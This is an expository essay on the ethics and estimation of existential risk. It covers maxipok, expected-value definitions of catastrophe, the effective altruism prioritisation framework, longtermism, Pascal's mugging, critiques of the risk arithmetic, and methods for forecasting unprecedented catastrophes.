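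### What the argument depends on

The argument relies on total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by their total well-being, when it counts unborn people. On that view, it is a loss if a person who would have been happy never exists. Other views, such as one that values friendship or beauty, reach a similar conclusion if they hold that more of what they value is always better and that it matters little when it exists.

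Bostrom also considered a "person-affecting" utilitarian, who cares mainly about people who exist now or will exist anyway. Sudden extinction would take an average of about 40 years from each of the 6 billion people then alive, or 240 billion years of life. Bostrom put that loss in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease. On this view, existential risk is very important but no longer outweighs everything else.

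The estimate of 10³⁸ digital minds rests on transhumanist assumptions, which also raise the stakes for people alive today. Bostrom thought it unreasonable to put the chance below about 1% that breakthroughs such as a cure for ageing would let some of them live to enjoy a settled universe, perhaps for billions of years of experience. That prospect would give them an enormous personal interest in avoiding catastrophe, but they would also need the technology to arrive before they died, so a person-affecting utilitarian has to balance safety against speed.

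*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) applies this second line of reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting if only people who already exist count. In an introduction to the online version, Bostrom explains that he left the impersonal question, how to minimise existential risk, for later work that "might never get done". The two papers do not contradict each other, because they count different people, but they show how much the case for safety over speed depends on counting future generations.

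The case depends much less on digital minds or settling other star systems, because any future that is very long compared with the delay gives the same result. Bostrom's 2013 paper includes a version in which people live only on Earth.

In that paper, Bostrom also looked for support outside utilitarianism. The philosopher Robert Adams had described the future of humanity as a vast shared project to which people owe some loyalty, and an existential catastrophe would end the project or badly restrict it. People might also have a duty to pass on what they inherited from their ancestors. These are good reasons to prevent a catastrophe, but Bostrom conceded that moral theories differ over how much priority prevention deserves. James Lenman, for example, argued that it hardly matters when humanity ends, provided it is not too soon.

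### The maxipok rule

Bostrom named his rule for setting priorities "maxipok", short for maximising the probability of an okay outcome (one without an existential disaster). Someone who follows it needs to compare options only by that probability.

Anyone following maxipok can therefore ignore many effects of a choice. Suppose a health minister must choose between a programme that would save a million lives and one that would make a pandemic slightly less likely to end humanity. The million lives would count only if saving them changed the chance of an existential disaster. The minister would also ignore whether the surviving civilisation was acceptable or wonderful, since both are okay outcomes.

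The same reasoning can justify overriding important moral and legal limits. Bostrom imagined a country that insisted on developing machines able to destroy all life, without adequate controls. If persuasion failed, he argued, other countries should be ready to use force, because preventing humanity's destruction would outweigh the usual ban on violating sovereignty. He restricted this to cases where doing nothing would probably lead to catastrophe, but someone would have to judge this before there was visible proof. Critics such as Cremer and Kemp later asked who should have that power.

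Bostrom called maxipok a rule of thumb and accepted that there are other moral aims. He preferred it to "maximin", the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. Some remote physical event could always destroy humanity without warning, so the worst case of every option is extinction. Bostrom argued that someone following maximin should therefore party, because that would be the best choice if everyone were about to die.

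### A tyranny with a small chance of escape

Cases in which humanity survives caused problems for the definition itself. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) begins with a global tyranny that nobody can escape. It lasts for thousands of years, until a volcanic eruption ruins harvests and everyone dies. If "existential catastrophe" means only extinction, the eruption is the catastrophe, although most of the damage happened when the regime took power. Bostrom's definition correctly identifies the regime's takeover as the catastrophe.

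They then changed the example to include a slight chance of escape. If people call the takeover an existential catastrophe and the regime later falls, they will have been wrong, because the loss was not permanent. But if they don't call it one, they exclude exactly the kind of event the concept was supposed to help prevent.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord's solution was to define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value". Expected value is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then summed. Say that the future is worth 100 units if humanity is free and nothing under the tyranny, and that, for simplicity, a free humanity is certain to get all 100. If the chance of escape is 2%, the expected value after the takeover is

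0.02 × 100 = 2 units

The takeover has destroyed 98% of the expected value, so it counts as an existential catastrophe at once, whatever happens later.

If the regime then closes off the last chance of escape, expected value falls from 2 to 0. This loss is a large fraction of what remained, so the same tyranny has produced two existential catastrophes. If people escape instead, expected value rises from 2 back to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord accepted both results. They called a large rise of this kind an "existential eucatastrophe", after J. R. R. Tolkien's word for a sudden turn for the better, and the chance of one "existential hope".

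This is consistent, but the concept no longer guarantees permanence, which was the main reason for having a separate category. It can also miss gradual losses. If ten events each remove a fifth of the remaining expected value, about 89% of the original value is lost, though no single event may have been large enough to qualify.

A harder problem is whose probabilities to use. Greaves, who thinks that something close to this definition may be the best available, tests it on a tyranny that secretly uses AI to make itself impossible to overthrow. Only the inner circle knows, and everyone else still hopes for a revolt. If expected value is based on the public's evidence, much of it is lost when people learn the truth. Their discovery then seems to be an existential catastrophe, even though the catastrophe had already happened.

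Cotton-Barratt and Ord had specified objective probabilities, which do not depend on what anyone knows. Greaves points out that if the basic laws of physics fix everything in advance, the objective probability of whatever happens was always 1, and no event could reduce expected value. Greaves suggests two solutions. The first is to use the chances that appear in ordinary descriptions of the world, as when President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis between one in three and even, but it is not clear which level of description to choose. The second is to keep probabilities based on evidence but ask what an event would cause, not what it would reveal, so that learning about the tyranny would not count as reducing expected value, because learning about it does not cause it.

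These refinements rarely affect what anyone should do, since the tyranny is worth preventing under every version of the definition. They matter more for forecasts, because experts asked for the probability of an existential catastrophe this century will give different answers depending on whether a tyranny that later falls counts as one.

### "Against Maxipok"

Even a perfect definition only divides outcomes into catastrophes and everything else, and a person following maxipok considers only that division. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue that this can lead to harmful decisions, even for people who care mainly about the long-term future.

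Suppose that small terrorist groups could use advanced biological weapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. It would also permanently lock in more authoritarian control and make all future civilisation 5% less valuable. If a surviving civilisation without this government is worth 100 units, the expected values are:

- Without the world government: 0.99 × 100 = 99
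- With the world government: 1.00 × 95 = 95

Someone following maxipok chooses the world government, which is the worse option. MacAskill and Assadi divide its effect into an "existential impact", a gain of 1 unit from the change in risk, and a "trajectory impact", a loss of 5 units from the change in how good a surviving civilisation would be. Maxipok excludes the trajectory impact because a 5% loss is far too small to be an existential catastrophe.

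The example shows that the rule can fail, but the result depends on the numbers. If the terrorists posed a 6% risk, the world government would be the better choice, by 95 units to 94. To know how often maxipok leads to the worse choice, we would need to know how common lasting but moderate losses are, and how large they are compared with the available reductions in risk.

Maxipok would nearly always work if every likely future were either close to worthless or close to the best possible. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption "Dichotomy". They quote Bostrom's remark that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely scenarios divide sharply into very good and very bad ones. They consider three reasons to expect such a division.

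Perhaps any reasonably good civilisation would eventually work out what is best and do it. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid hearing the arguments. There may also be a limit to how good a future can be, so that most flourishing civilisations come close to it. But MacAskill and Assadi see no matching limit to how bad a future can be, so futures with negative value could still vary greatly.

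The remaining possibility is that the best use of resources is thousands of times better than almost any other, which would make every future without it close to worthless by comparison. They are undecided about this, but even if it is true, different groups might control different parts of space. If half the resources went to the best use and half to something nearly worthless, the future would have about half its possible value, putting it between the two extremes.

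Another defence of maxipok is that smaller changes fade. The effects of a bad constitution might disappear over millions of years, but extinction would be permanent. MacAskill and Assadi answer that some arrangements could also last indefinitely. An advanced AI told to enforce a constitution could make exact copies of itself and compare them with stored originals to check that its goals had not drifted. Star systems may also be easier to defend than to conquer, so the first groups to claim them might keep them. Shorter-lived events could affect who is in charge when such lasting arrangements become possible. A dictator who held power for ten years could use that time to secure another twenty, and might obtain such an AI during those twenty years.

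They judge that this kind of lock-in is at least as likely this century as extinction. If so, it deserves attention even when the result would fall well short of catastrophe. They propose working on "grand challenges", decisions that could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Their suggestions include requiring governments to renew major treaties periodically and temporarily banning claims to resources in space.

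The paper's summary, *Against Maxipok*, drew several replies on the Effective Altruism Forum. Cotton-Barratt objected that a rule of thumb cannot be false and should be judged by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules people might realistically follow. Showing that better actions exist, he argued, does not tell anyone how to find them. He also suggested a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which most of the bad arrangements that could become permanent might leave the future with less than 10% of the value it could otherwise have had. If so, they would be existential catastrophes themselves, and maxipok would already cover them.

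Another commenter thought rivals would find maxipok easier to agree on. The United States, China and Russia might all promise not to end the world, but they would find it much harder to agree on which values or institutions to make permanent.

MacAskill and Assadi have a good case against making existential risk reduction priorities one to four. But they have not shown that people would do better in practice by pursuing grand challenges, which requires predicting both what will last and whether it will be good. Their disagreement with Cotton-Barratt is largely about how much value a typical lock-in would destroy, and nobody has a reliable way to measure that.

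### Why the classes say little about causes

Researchers use the outcome approach to decide which dangers belong to the field and to compare dangers that otherwise have little in common. The approach also includes possibilities that people studying only bombs or only asteroids had no reason to consider, such as a permanent tyranny, and dangers that nobody has thought of yet. Each of Bostrom's four lists from 2002 has an entry for "something unforeseen", which he could include only because he organised the lists by outcome.

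For the same reason, the classes contain little information about causes. The 2002 paper lists a badly programmed superintelligence under both bangs and shrieks, depending on whether it destroys humanity or takes over and pursues the wrong goals. A repressive world government is a crunch if it stops technological progress and a shriek if it comes to rule a posthuman world. Nuclear war might lead to a bang or a crunch, but knowing which would not help a diplomat prevent the war.

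Thinking about outcomes can at least show what a causal account would have to explain. Bostrom noted in 2013 that for civilisation to collapse and recover repeatedly, something would have to be strong enough to bring it down every time, too weak to kill everyone, and able to recur whatever people had learned from the last collapse. An account of a single permanent collapse would have to explain why the survivors never rebuild. Bostrom suggested a few possible reasons in a footnote, including the loss of some critical resource, but he did not work out how any of them would happen.

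## From 2009: deciding which risks deserve the next unit of effort

The outcome approach does not settle which danger researchers should work on next, a question that effective altruism made central. The movement took shape after 2009, when the philosopher Toby Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to the charities they think do the most good. Most of them began with global poverty. They compared charities by how much good the next dollar would do, which can produce a very different ranking from comparing how bad the problems are overall. Some of them later asked the same question about human extinction.

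The movement also brought money. Beard and Torres credit the movement with supporting existing institutes and helping to found new ones, including the Cambridge centre in 2012. They add that its way of choosing problems drew researchers towards engineered pandemics as well as advanced AI.

### Three ratios

The movement's main tool for comparing problems came from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy. It scores a problem on importance (how much good it would do to solve it), tractability (how much progress extra effort would bring) and neglectedness (how little effort it gets already). The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, turned these into three ratios:

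- Importance = good done ÷ % of the problem solved
- Tractability = % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources
- Neglectedness = % increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiplying the three together cancels "% of the problem solved" and "% increase in resources", leaving good done per extra dollar, or per extra person if effort is counted in people.

Nobody can measure that result directly, but each ratio corresponds to a question that people can at least try to answer. How much better would the world be without this problem? If everyone working on it doubled their efforts, what share of it would they solve? How much do people already spend on it? Current spending matters because of diminishing returns. People tend to take the best opportunities first, so an extra dollar usually achieves less in a crowded field than in a neglected one.

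### Two invented risks

Suppose a donor has $1 million to give. Risk A has a 3% chance of ending humanity this century, and the world spends $200 million a year on it. Risk B has a 1% chance, and the world spends $20 million a year on it. Doubling the spending on either risk would reduce its chance of ending humanity by a tenth.

| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk removed by solving 1% of the problem | 0.03 percentage points | 0.01 percentage points |
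| Share solved by a 1% increase in resources | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Increase in resources from an extra $1 million | 0.5% | 5% |
| Risk removed by the extra $1 million | 15 in a million | 50 in a million |

B is three times less likely than A, but the donor does over three times as much good by giving to B. (The sum treats a 5% increase as a twentieth of a doubling. With diminishing returns the first dollars would do better than that, but by nearly the same factor for both risks.)

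Suppose B is harder to reduce than the donor thought, so doubling the spending would remove only 2% of it. The extra $1 million then lowers the risk by 10 in a million, and A becomes the higher priority.

Tractability is usually the hardest of the three to estimate, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges, and two well-informed people could easily disagree about it by a factor of five. The organisation gives its ratings in points, with two points for each factor of ten, and is reasonably confident in a ranking only when the gap is at least four points, or a hundredfold difference. The gap between A and B is about one point, which is too small to rank them confidently by this standard.

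### Beckstead's case for the far future

The framework does not define what counts as good. A donor who cares only about people alive today and one who cares equally about people born in a million years can use the same three ratios and get very different rankings. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher and former director of research at Giving What We Can (Muehlhauser 2013, *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future*), made the most detailed early case for the second view, later named longtermism.

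Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, argued that what matters most is the general course humanity's descendants follow over the coming millions, billions and trillions of years. He reasoned that humanity might last that long, that this possibility gives the future enormous expected value, and that people today can change its course enough for the argument to hold, since making the future even one millionth better would suffice.

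To estimate the length of the future, he put the chance of surviving for a billion years at no less than 1%, because a lower figure would claim too much knowledge. If humanity got that far, he gave it at least a 1% chance of settling other stars and lasting for 100 trillion years, as long as the longest-lived stars burn. The expected length is then at least

1% × 1% × 100 trillion years = 10 billion years

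Four assumptions turn those years into value:

- **Period Independence.** The value that a good century adds does not depend on how other centuries go.
- **Additionality.** A century full of good lives is better than an empty one.
- **Temporal Impartiality.** The value of a century does not depend on its date.
- **Risk Neutrality.** A one-in-a-million chance of a benefit is worth a millionth of that benefit.

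Beckstead defended Period Independence with a story. World leaders decide to build a defence against asteroids, mainly for the sake of future generations. Scientists then discover that an earlier civilisation, now out of reach, planted life on Earth, and that its many members had wonderful lives. If extra good lives count for less when there have already been many, this discovery gives the leaders less reason to build the defence, which Beckstead found hard to believe.

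For Temporal Impartiality, he borrowed an example from Parfit in which someone leaves broken glass in a wood and a child steps on it. Economists often discount future harms by a fixed percentage each year. At 5%, an injury 110 years from now would count for less than a hundredth as much as the same injury 10 years from now.

Under these assumptions, making this century go twice as well worldwide would add one century's worth of value. Reducing existential risk by one in a million would add a millionth of 10 billion years, which is 10,000 years, or 100 centuries. Beckstead called his arguments highly speculative and said he did not have great confidence in the thesis.

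### Targeted and broad work

Beckstead distinguished targeted attempts to shape the future, such as deflecting an asteroid, from broad ones, such as improving education or political institutions, and he did not conclude that everyone should work on extinction. In a talk that July, *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future* (Beckstead, 2013), he described the choice as one between preparing for specific challenges and making humanity better at dealing with whatever comes.

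Broad work relies on ripple effects. If someone cures a child's blindness, the child may grow up to earn more, teach others or invent something, and those people affect others in turn. Beckstead tried to estimate how much such effects could matter. Suppose there is a 1% chance of war between major nuclear powers this century, a 1% chance that it becomes a large nuclear war, and a 1% chance that such a war kills everyone. If faster progress took humanity through the century in 99 years instead of 100, and so cut the chance of war by 1% of itself, extinction would become less likely by

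1% × 1% × 1% × 1% = 1 in 100 million

Multiplying that by 10 billion years gives 100 extra years of civilisation. Beckstead accepted that a similar calculation might show that faster progress removes 100 years, because it also brings dangerous technology sooner. He thought it unlikely that the two effects would cancel exactly, but a donor who does not know whether the overall effect is good or bad cannot do much with an estimate of its size.

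One of his uncomfortable suggestions was that saving a life in a rich country might have larger ripple effects than saving one in a poor country. Most effective altruists had started out prioritizing poor countries because saving a life costs far less there.

*Broad vs narrow interventions*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives Ord's argument for targeted work. Broad work receives tens of thousands of times more funding, so even people who disagree about its merits should expect the next dollar to do more good if spent on targeted work. This argument again relies on the neglectedness criterion, and it is decisive only if the best opportunities in education and government have mostly been taken. Ten years after Beckstead, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) returned to the issue in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, asking whether the case for longtermism covers more than a small set of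 risks.

Beckstead rejected maxipok because small but lasting improvements in values or institutions might be easier to achieve than preventing a catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi also rejected it thirteen years later.

### Bostrom's figure of 2013

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the 2013 paper that revised his classes of catastrophe, Bostrom gave the most quoted calculation in this literature. He took an estimate that the future could hold 10⁵⁴ years of life for minds running on computers, or 10⁵² lives of a century each. He then supposed that this estimate had only a 1% chance of being right, and that someone could reduce existential risk by "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point". That reduction is 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻², or 10⁻²⁰. The expected gain is

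10⁵² lives × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives

But Bostrom wrote that the reduction would be worth "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives", which is 10¹¹ × 10⁹, or 10²⁰ lives. His inputs give a figure ten billion times larger, or a trillion times larger if counted in years of life instead of lives. Beard and Torres quote the sentence correctly, so the discrepancy is in the original. It is most likely an arithmetic slip, though the sentence is still true as an understatement.

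The slip does not affect Bostrom's conclusion, since even 10²⁰ lives is about a billion times the number of people ever born. But an estimate that can change by a factor of ten billion without changing the advice is of very little help to a funder deciding how much to spend, or on which risk.

### Pascal's mugging

A calculation that multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous payoff faces an objection called Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks a passer-by for her wallet and promises to use magic powers to create 10³⁰ happy lives in return. She is almost certain that he is lying. But if she thinks there is even a 1 in 10²⁰ chance that he is telling the truth, the expected benefit is 10¹⁰ lives, more than the number of people now alive. She should hand over the wallet if she goes by expected value alone. If she thinks the chance is lower, he can promise enough extra lives to make up the difference.

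Hardly anyone thinks she should pay, so, as Beard and Torres note, a critic can treat Bostrom's calculation as a reason to reject the reasoning behind it.

One reply is that the chance of preventing extinction is not so small. Beckstead's argument required reducing extinction risk by only one in a million, and he pointed to past efforts that plausibly achieved this, such as tracking most of the large asteroids near Earth. This reply works well for governments and for humanity as a whole, but less well for a single donor, whose own chance of making the difference may be far smaller.

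Another reply is to put a ceiling on how much any outcome can be worth, so that no promise can make up for a tiny probability. Beckstead showed the drawback with an example in which someone is sure to get a very good outcome and may swap it for a 99% chance of a vastly better one. Most people would accept, and would accept again if offered 99% of that chance for something vastly better still. After 2,000 such swaps, their chance of getting anything is about one in 500 million. To avoid this, they must at some point refuse to give up a hundredth of their chance, however large the improvement. Beckstead called refusal "timid" and acceptance "reckless", and found that recklessness leads to fanaticism, the view that any chance of an infinitely good outcome beats any chance of a finite one.

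He had no solution, so he advised people to keep using their inconsistent principles, but "tastefully", because nobody had found a consistent set that did better. This leaves each person to judge when an expected value calculation has gone too far.

### When high risk makes prevention less valuable

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who want more work on existential risk weaken their case when they say, as they often do, that the danger is high. He accepts expected value and total utilitarianism for the sake of argument, and challenges only the arithmetic.

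His simplest model gives every century of human life the same value and the same risk of extinction, r. If humanity survives this century, it can expect 1/r centuries in all, counting this one. That is 5 centuries if the risk is 20%, and 1,000 if it is 0.1%. Now suppose that people reduce this century's risk by a fraction f of itself. The chance of surviving rises by f × r, so the gain is

f × r × 1/r = f

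The level of risk cancels out, so reducing it by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century whether it started at 20% or 2%. A tenth of a higher risk is a larger reduction, but the future it protects is likely to be shorter, because something else will probably kill everyone soon afterwards. By contrast, reducing risk by a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when risk is high. Going from 20% to 19% gains a twentieth of a century, while going from 2% to 1% gains half a century.

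Thorstad then lets later centuries be worth more than this one, for example because more people are alive. With linear growth, the hundredth century is worth 100 times the first, and with quadratic growth, 10,000 times. Reducing this century's risk by a tenth of itself then gains, in units of the present century:

| Value of later centuries | 20% risk per century | 2% risk | 0.2% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
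| Constant | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Linear growth | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| Quadratic growth | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |

The gains become astronomical only for people who think the risk is low.

Thorstad sees one good solution, which is to suppose that humanity is living through a "time of perils". Sagan described such a period, when a species has the power to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control that power. If risk is high now but will soon fall to almost nothing, surviving this century makes a very long future possible.

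The value of reducing risk now depends heavily on how soon the risk will fall for good. Suppose the risk is 20% per century and later drops permanently to 0.01%, and that people cut this century's risk to 18%. This adds 200 centuries to humanity's expected future if the high risk ends with this century, and about 82 if it lasts five centuries. If it lasts twenty, the gain is only about 3, because humanity would probably not survive the other nineteen.

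Thorstad thinks the evidence for the time of perils is weak, but his opponents do not need to be confident in it. If there is a 1% chance that the perils end with this century, the expected gain is about 2 centuries, twenty times the gain under the simple model, and it is larger if the later risk is below 0.01%. Beckstead's 1% chance of surviving for a billion years also depends on a small chance of lasting safety, since nothing survives that long unless the risk becomes tiny. Much therefore depends on whether the probability of lasting safety should be 1% or 0.001%, and neither side has good evidence about the distant future.

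### Cumulative risk and background risk

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applied similar reasoning to published estimates. One, a more modest calculation from Bostrom's 2013 paper, assumed that a billion people live on Earth for another billion years. That makes 10¹⁶ lives, so reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would save 100 million.

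Thorstad objects that the reduction has to apply to the cumulative risk over the whole billion years, which is ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the average risk would have to be below about two in a million per century. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15 to 20%, roughly 100,000 times higher. The seemingly tiny reduction would therefore require an enormous and permanent change, most of it beyond the control of anyone alive today.

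He also recalculated a well-known estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They had estimated the cost-effectiveness of spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1% in relative terms, assuming that Earth would otherwise have a population of ten billion for a million years. One of their three models gave a cost of $18 to $50 per year of life saved. But a civilisation that avoids a biological catastrophe may still be destroyed by something else, such as nuclear war. With a total risk of 20% per century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the spending reduces the risk only in this century, the cost rises further, to between $35,000 and $100,000.

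For comparison, Thorstad puts the best global health charities at about $100 per year of life. On these figures, a donor would do far more good by buying mosquito nets. But many governments value a year of life at tens of thousands of dollars, so they would still count some of the corrected estimates as cost-effective. The result again depends on the total risk. At 1% per century, allowing for background risk leaves the original estimate of $18 to $50 unchanged.

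His third mistake is to assume that the population will stay large for as long as humanity survives. Under standard demographic models, it has a significant chance of falling well below one billion.

### Does neglectedness mislead?

Other critics object that the framework steers people away from large problems that already receive a lot of attention. *Against neglectedness*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes people who dismiss climate change because it is not very neglected. It notes that 80,000 Hours had listed the $8 billion a year the US government spends on climate change as an argument against working on it. The essay argues that no entrepreneur would avoid an industry just because a lot of money had gone into it.

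Another objection in the essay is that the middle terms of the three ratios cancel, so their real values cannot matter. They do cancel, but splitting up a quantity is still useful if the parts are easier to estimate than the whole.

The objections to assuming diminishing returns are better. Some work, such as developing a vaccine, is useful only once it is finished, so the last year of effort is worth as much as the first. Early groundwork can make later work more productive. A very large problem may also have so many good opportunities that returns hardly fall. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* argues that even if returns diminish, the more neglected of two problems may not be the better choice. Broi's *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change* criticises the same assumptions and connects them to the complaint that effective altruists overlook changes to large institutions.

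The full calculation can account for most of this. If doubling the money spent on the invented risk A removed 40% of the danger instead of 10%, an extra $1 million would reduce the risk by 60 in a million, compared with 50 in a million for B, so the more crowded problem would come first. People go wrong when they ignore the other two ratios and treat crowding alone as a reason to rank a problem lower.

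How broadly a problem is defined also affects how pressing it looks. Many people work on preventing nuclear war, but few work on how to grow food after one. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less neglected problems* uses this example to argue for judging solutions as well as problems. 80,000 Hours itself warns that narrowly defined problems tend to score better than broad ones, so someone could make a favourite cause look more pressing by defining it more narrowly.

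### Counting only people now alive

The case for spending more on prevention may not depend on the distant future. 80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks* gives a simple calculation. With ten billion people alive in the middle of the century, a 3% chance of extinction over a hundred years means 300 million expected deaths, probably more than the diseases of poverty will cause in that time.

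Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, make the argument in the terms that US government agencies already use. They propose a ten-year programme that includes prototype vaccines, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, taking nuclear missiles off high alert, and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade. The benefit to Americans follows in four steps:

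1. With fewer than nine billion people in the world, each American has at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe. The programme therefore reduces each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. The Department of Transportation's lowest value for saving a life is $7 million, which makes the total worth $1.27 trillion.
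4. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.

About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. Their share alone is worth $517 billion, which is more than the programme costs.

The weakest input is the estimate that the programme would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley support it by asking readers to imagine many worlds like this one and judge whether the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. The estimate is an informed guess, and on their most cautious assumptions the programme breaks even at about 0.06 points. But they chose low values for other inputs. With the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, it would break even at about 0.025 points.

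This argument avoids most of the earlier objections. Thorstad's models do not affect it, because it gives no value to later centuries, and a chance of one in a thousand is far higher than the odds in Pascal's mugging. Shulman and Thornley also think it suits a democracy better. They argue that a government which treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad would have to demand extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, and that voters would not accept this. It might, for example, cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies whose residents trained to rebuild civilisation.

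Shulman and Thornley claim that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a longtermist policy. That is harder to check, since no government has tried either policy. In Parfit's comparison, a government that counted only present lives would treat a war that kills everyone as barely worse than one that kills 99%. It would see little reason to build refuges, which protect few people now but might allow survivors to start again. Shulman and Thornley suggest that longtermists try to persuade the public to pay for refuges as well.

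## From 2008 to the present: estimating the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe

The donor who compared the invented risks A and B knew that A had a 3% chance of ending humanity this century and B a 1% chance. Nobody has such firm figures for real dangers, and the choice of which risk to fund depends on them. With A at 3%, an extra $1 million does about three times as much good when spent on B as when spent on A. If A's probability were 0.3%, it would do more than thirty times as much good. If A's probability were 30%, the money would do more good spent on A.

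Insurers estimate the probability of a house fire by counting past fires, but this method doesn't work for human extinction, which has never happened. Most researchers in the field therefore treat a probability as a degree of belief, which a person updates by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. There is so little evidence about extinction that the starting belief can determine the estimate, whereas in most sciences the evidence soon outweighs it.

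The historical record can also mislead. If an event had wiped out our ancestors, nobody would be here to find traces of it, so the record we see would contain no such event whether they were common or rare. Researchers call this gap the "anthropic shadow". A forecast may also turn out wrong because people believed it and reduced the danger.

### Ten methods compared

Researchers have published plenty of figures anyway. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 of them, covering 13 kinds of hazard. They rated ten methods on four criteria:

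- **Rigour:** how well the method uses the limited evidence.
- **Uncertainty:** how well it measures and reports what nobody knows.
- **Accessibility:** whether a small research group could use it.
- **Utility:** whether the results are credible and help people choose what to do.

They describe the ratings as informal.

| Method | Where the number comes from | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
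|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments | General reasoning, such as the doomsday argument | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Toy models | Past frequencies, or a short chain of events | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | A diagram of failures that could combine into a disaster | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | A similar diagram in which failures can depend on each other | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
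| Adapted large models | An existing model of, say, the climate or influenza | High | High | Very low | High |
| Individual opinion | One person's judgement | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | The median or average of many judgements | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Weighted surveys | The same, with more weight on better forecasters | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured elicitation | Experts who compare reasons and revise their answers | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
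| Prediction markets | The price of a bet on the outcome | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

Careful researchers can reach very different estimates with the same toy model. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby used one to estimate the chance that laboratory work on more dangerous influenza strains would start a pandemic, and so did Ron Fouchier. The model multiplies the chance that a worker becomes infected by the chance that the infection then escapes. Their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million.

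Counting past events can also mislead researchers when the events are rare. Suppose that asteroids of a certain size hit the Earth with a probability of 0.004 a year. The chance of seeing none in a century is 0.996¹⁰⁰, or about 67%, so a researcher with a hundred years of records would probably find no impacts and underestimate the risk. Counting near misses as well would help, and some researchers have done this for nuclear war.

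Fault trees, which engineers developed to study system failures, begin with the disaster and work backwards. The modeller multiplies two safeguards' probabilities of failure if both must fail to cause the disaster, and roughly adds them if either failure is enough. But simple multiplication gives the wrong answer when one power cut could disable both safeguards. Bayesian networks can handle such links, but they require the modeller to supply many more probabilities. In 2020, Beard and colleagues knew of nobody who had applied a Bayesian network directly to existential risk.

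Researchers have since proposed risk models for AI. At one workshop, 22 experts considered a Bayesian network for setting risk thresholds alongside a method based on scenarios. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that there is still no consensus on the best approach. To build a traditional fault tree, engineers must list the ways a system might fail, which is much easier for a nuclear reactor than for a general-purpose AI system.

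Opinion fills the gap. In the 2020 review, 45% of the sources relied at least partly on someone's judgement without pointing to a specific model, data or argument. That included every source on AI. Opinion can be useful, but combining opinions is harder than it looks. Imagine three experts on superintelligence:

| | Chance that someone builds it | Chance of extinction if so | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
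| First expert | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |
| Second expert | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Third expert | 10% | 90% | 9% |

The median answer to each of the first two questions is 50%, and multiplying the medians gives 25%. The median of the experts' own overall estimates is 9%, and researchers could honestly report either figure.

Structured elicitation tries to improve the judgements before combining them. In the Delphi technique, its best-known form, experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's reasons and then answer again. A good interviewer can also change experts' judgements. When David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease about a natural disease that kills a billion people, they disputed that it could ever happen. He asked them what would make it impossible, and then what properties such a disease would need. By the end only one still ruled it out, arguing that public health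 services would always stop it in time.

### Which method for which purpose

No method came out best overall. Beard and colleagues suggest using analytical arguments to set starting beliefs, and toy models to stimulate research or refine those beliefs. Fault trees and Bayesian networks are more useful for deciding which safeguard to strengthen. Large models suit well-funded teams studying pandemics, climate change or asteroids. Prediction markets might work for near misses but not for extinction, since nobody could collect the winnings. They recommend structured elicitation for AI, where most surveys had simply pooled answers.

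Its sharpest criticism is that researchers often left out their reasoning or their level of confidence, though including both would have taken little effort, and that the field kept repeating weak estimates when better ones existed.

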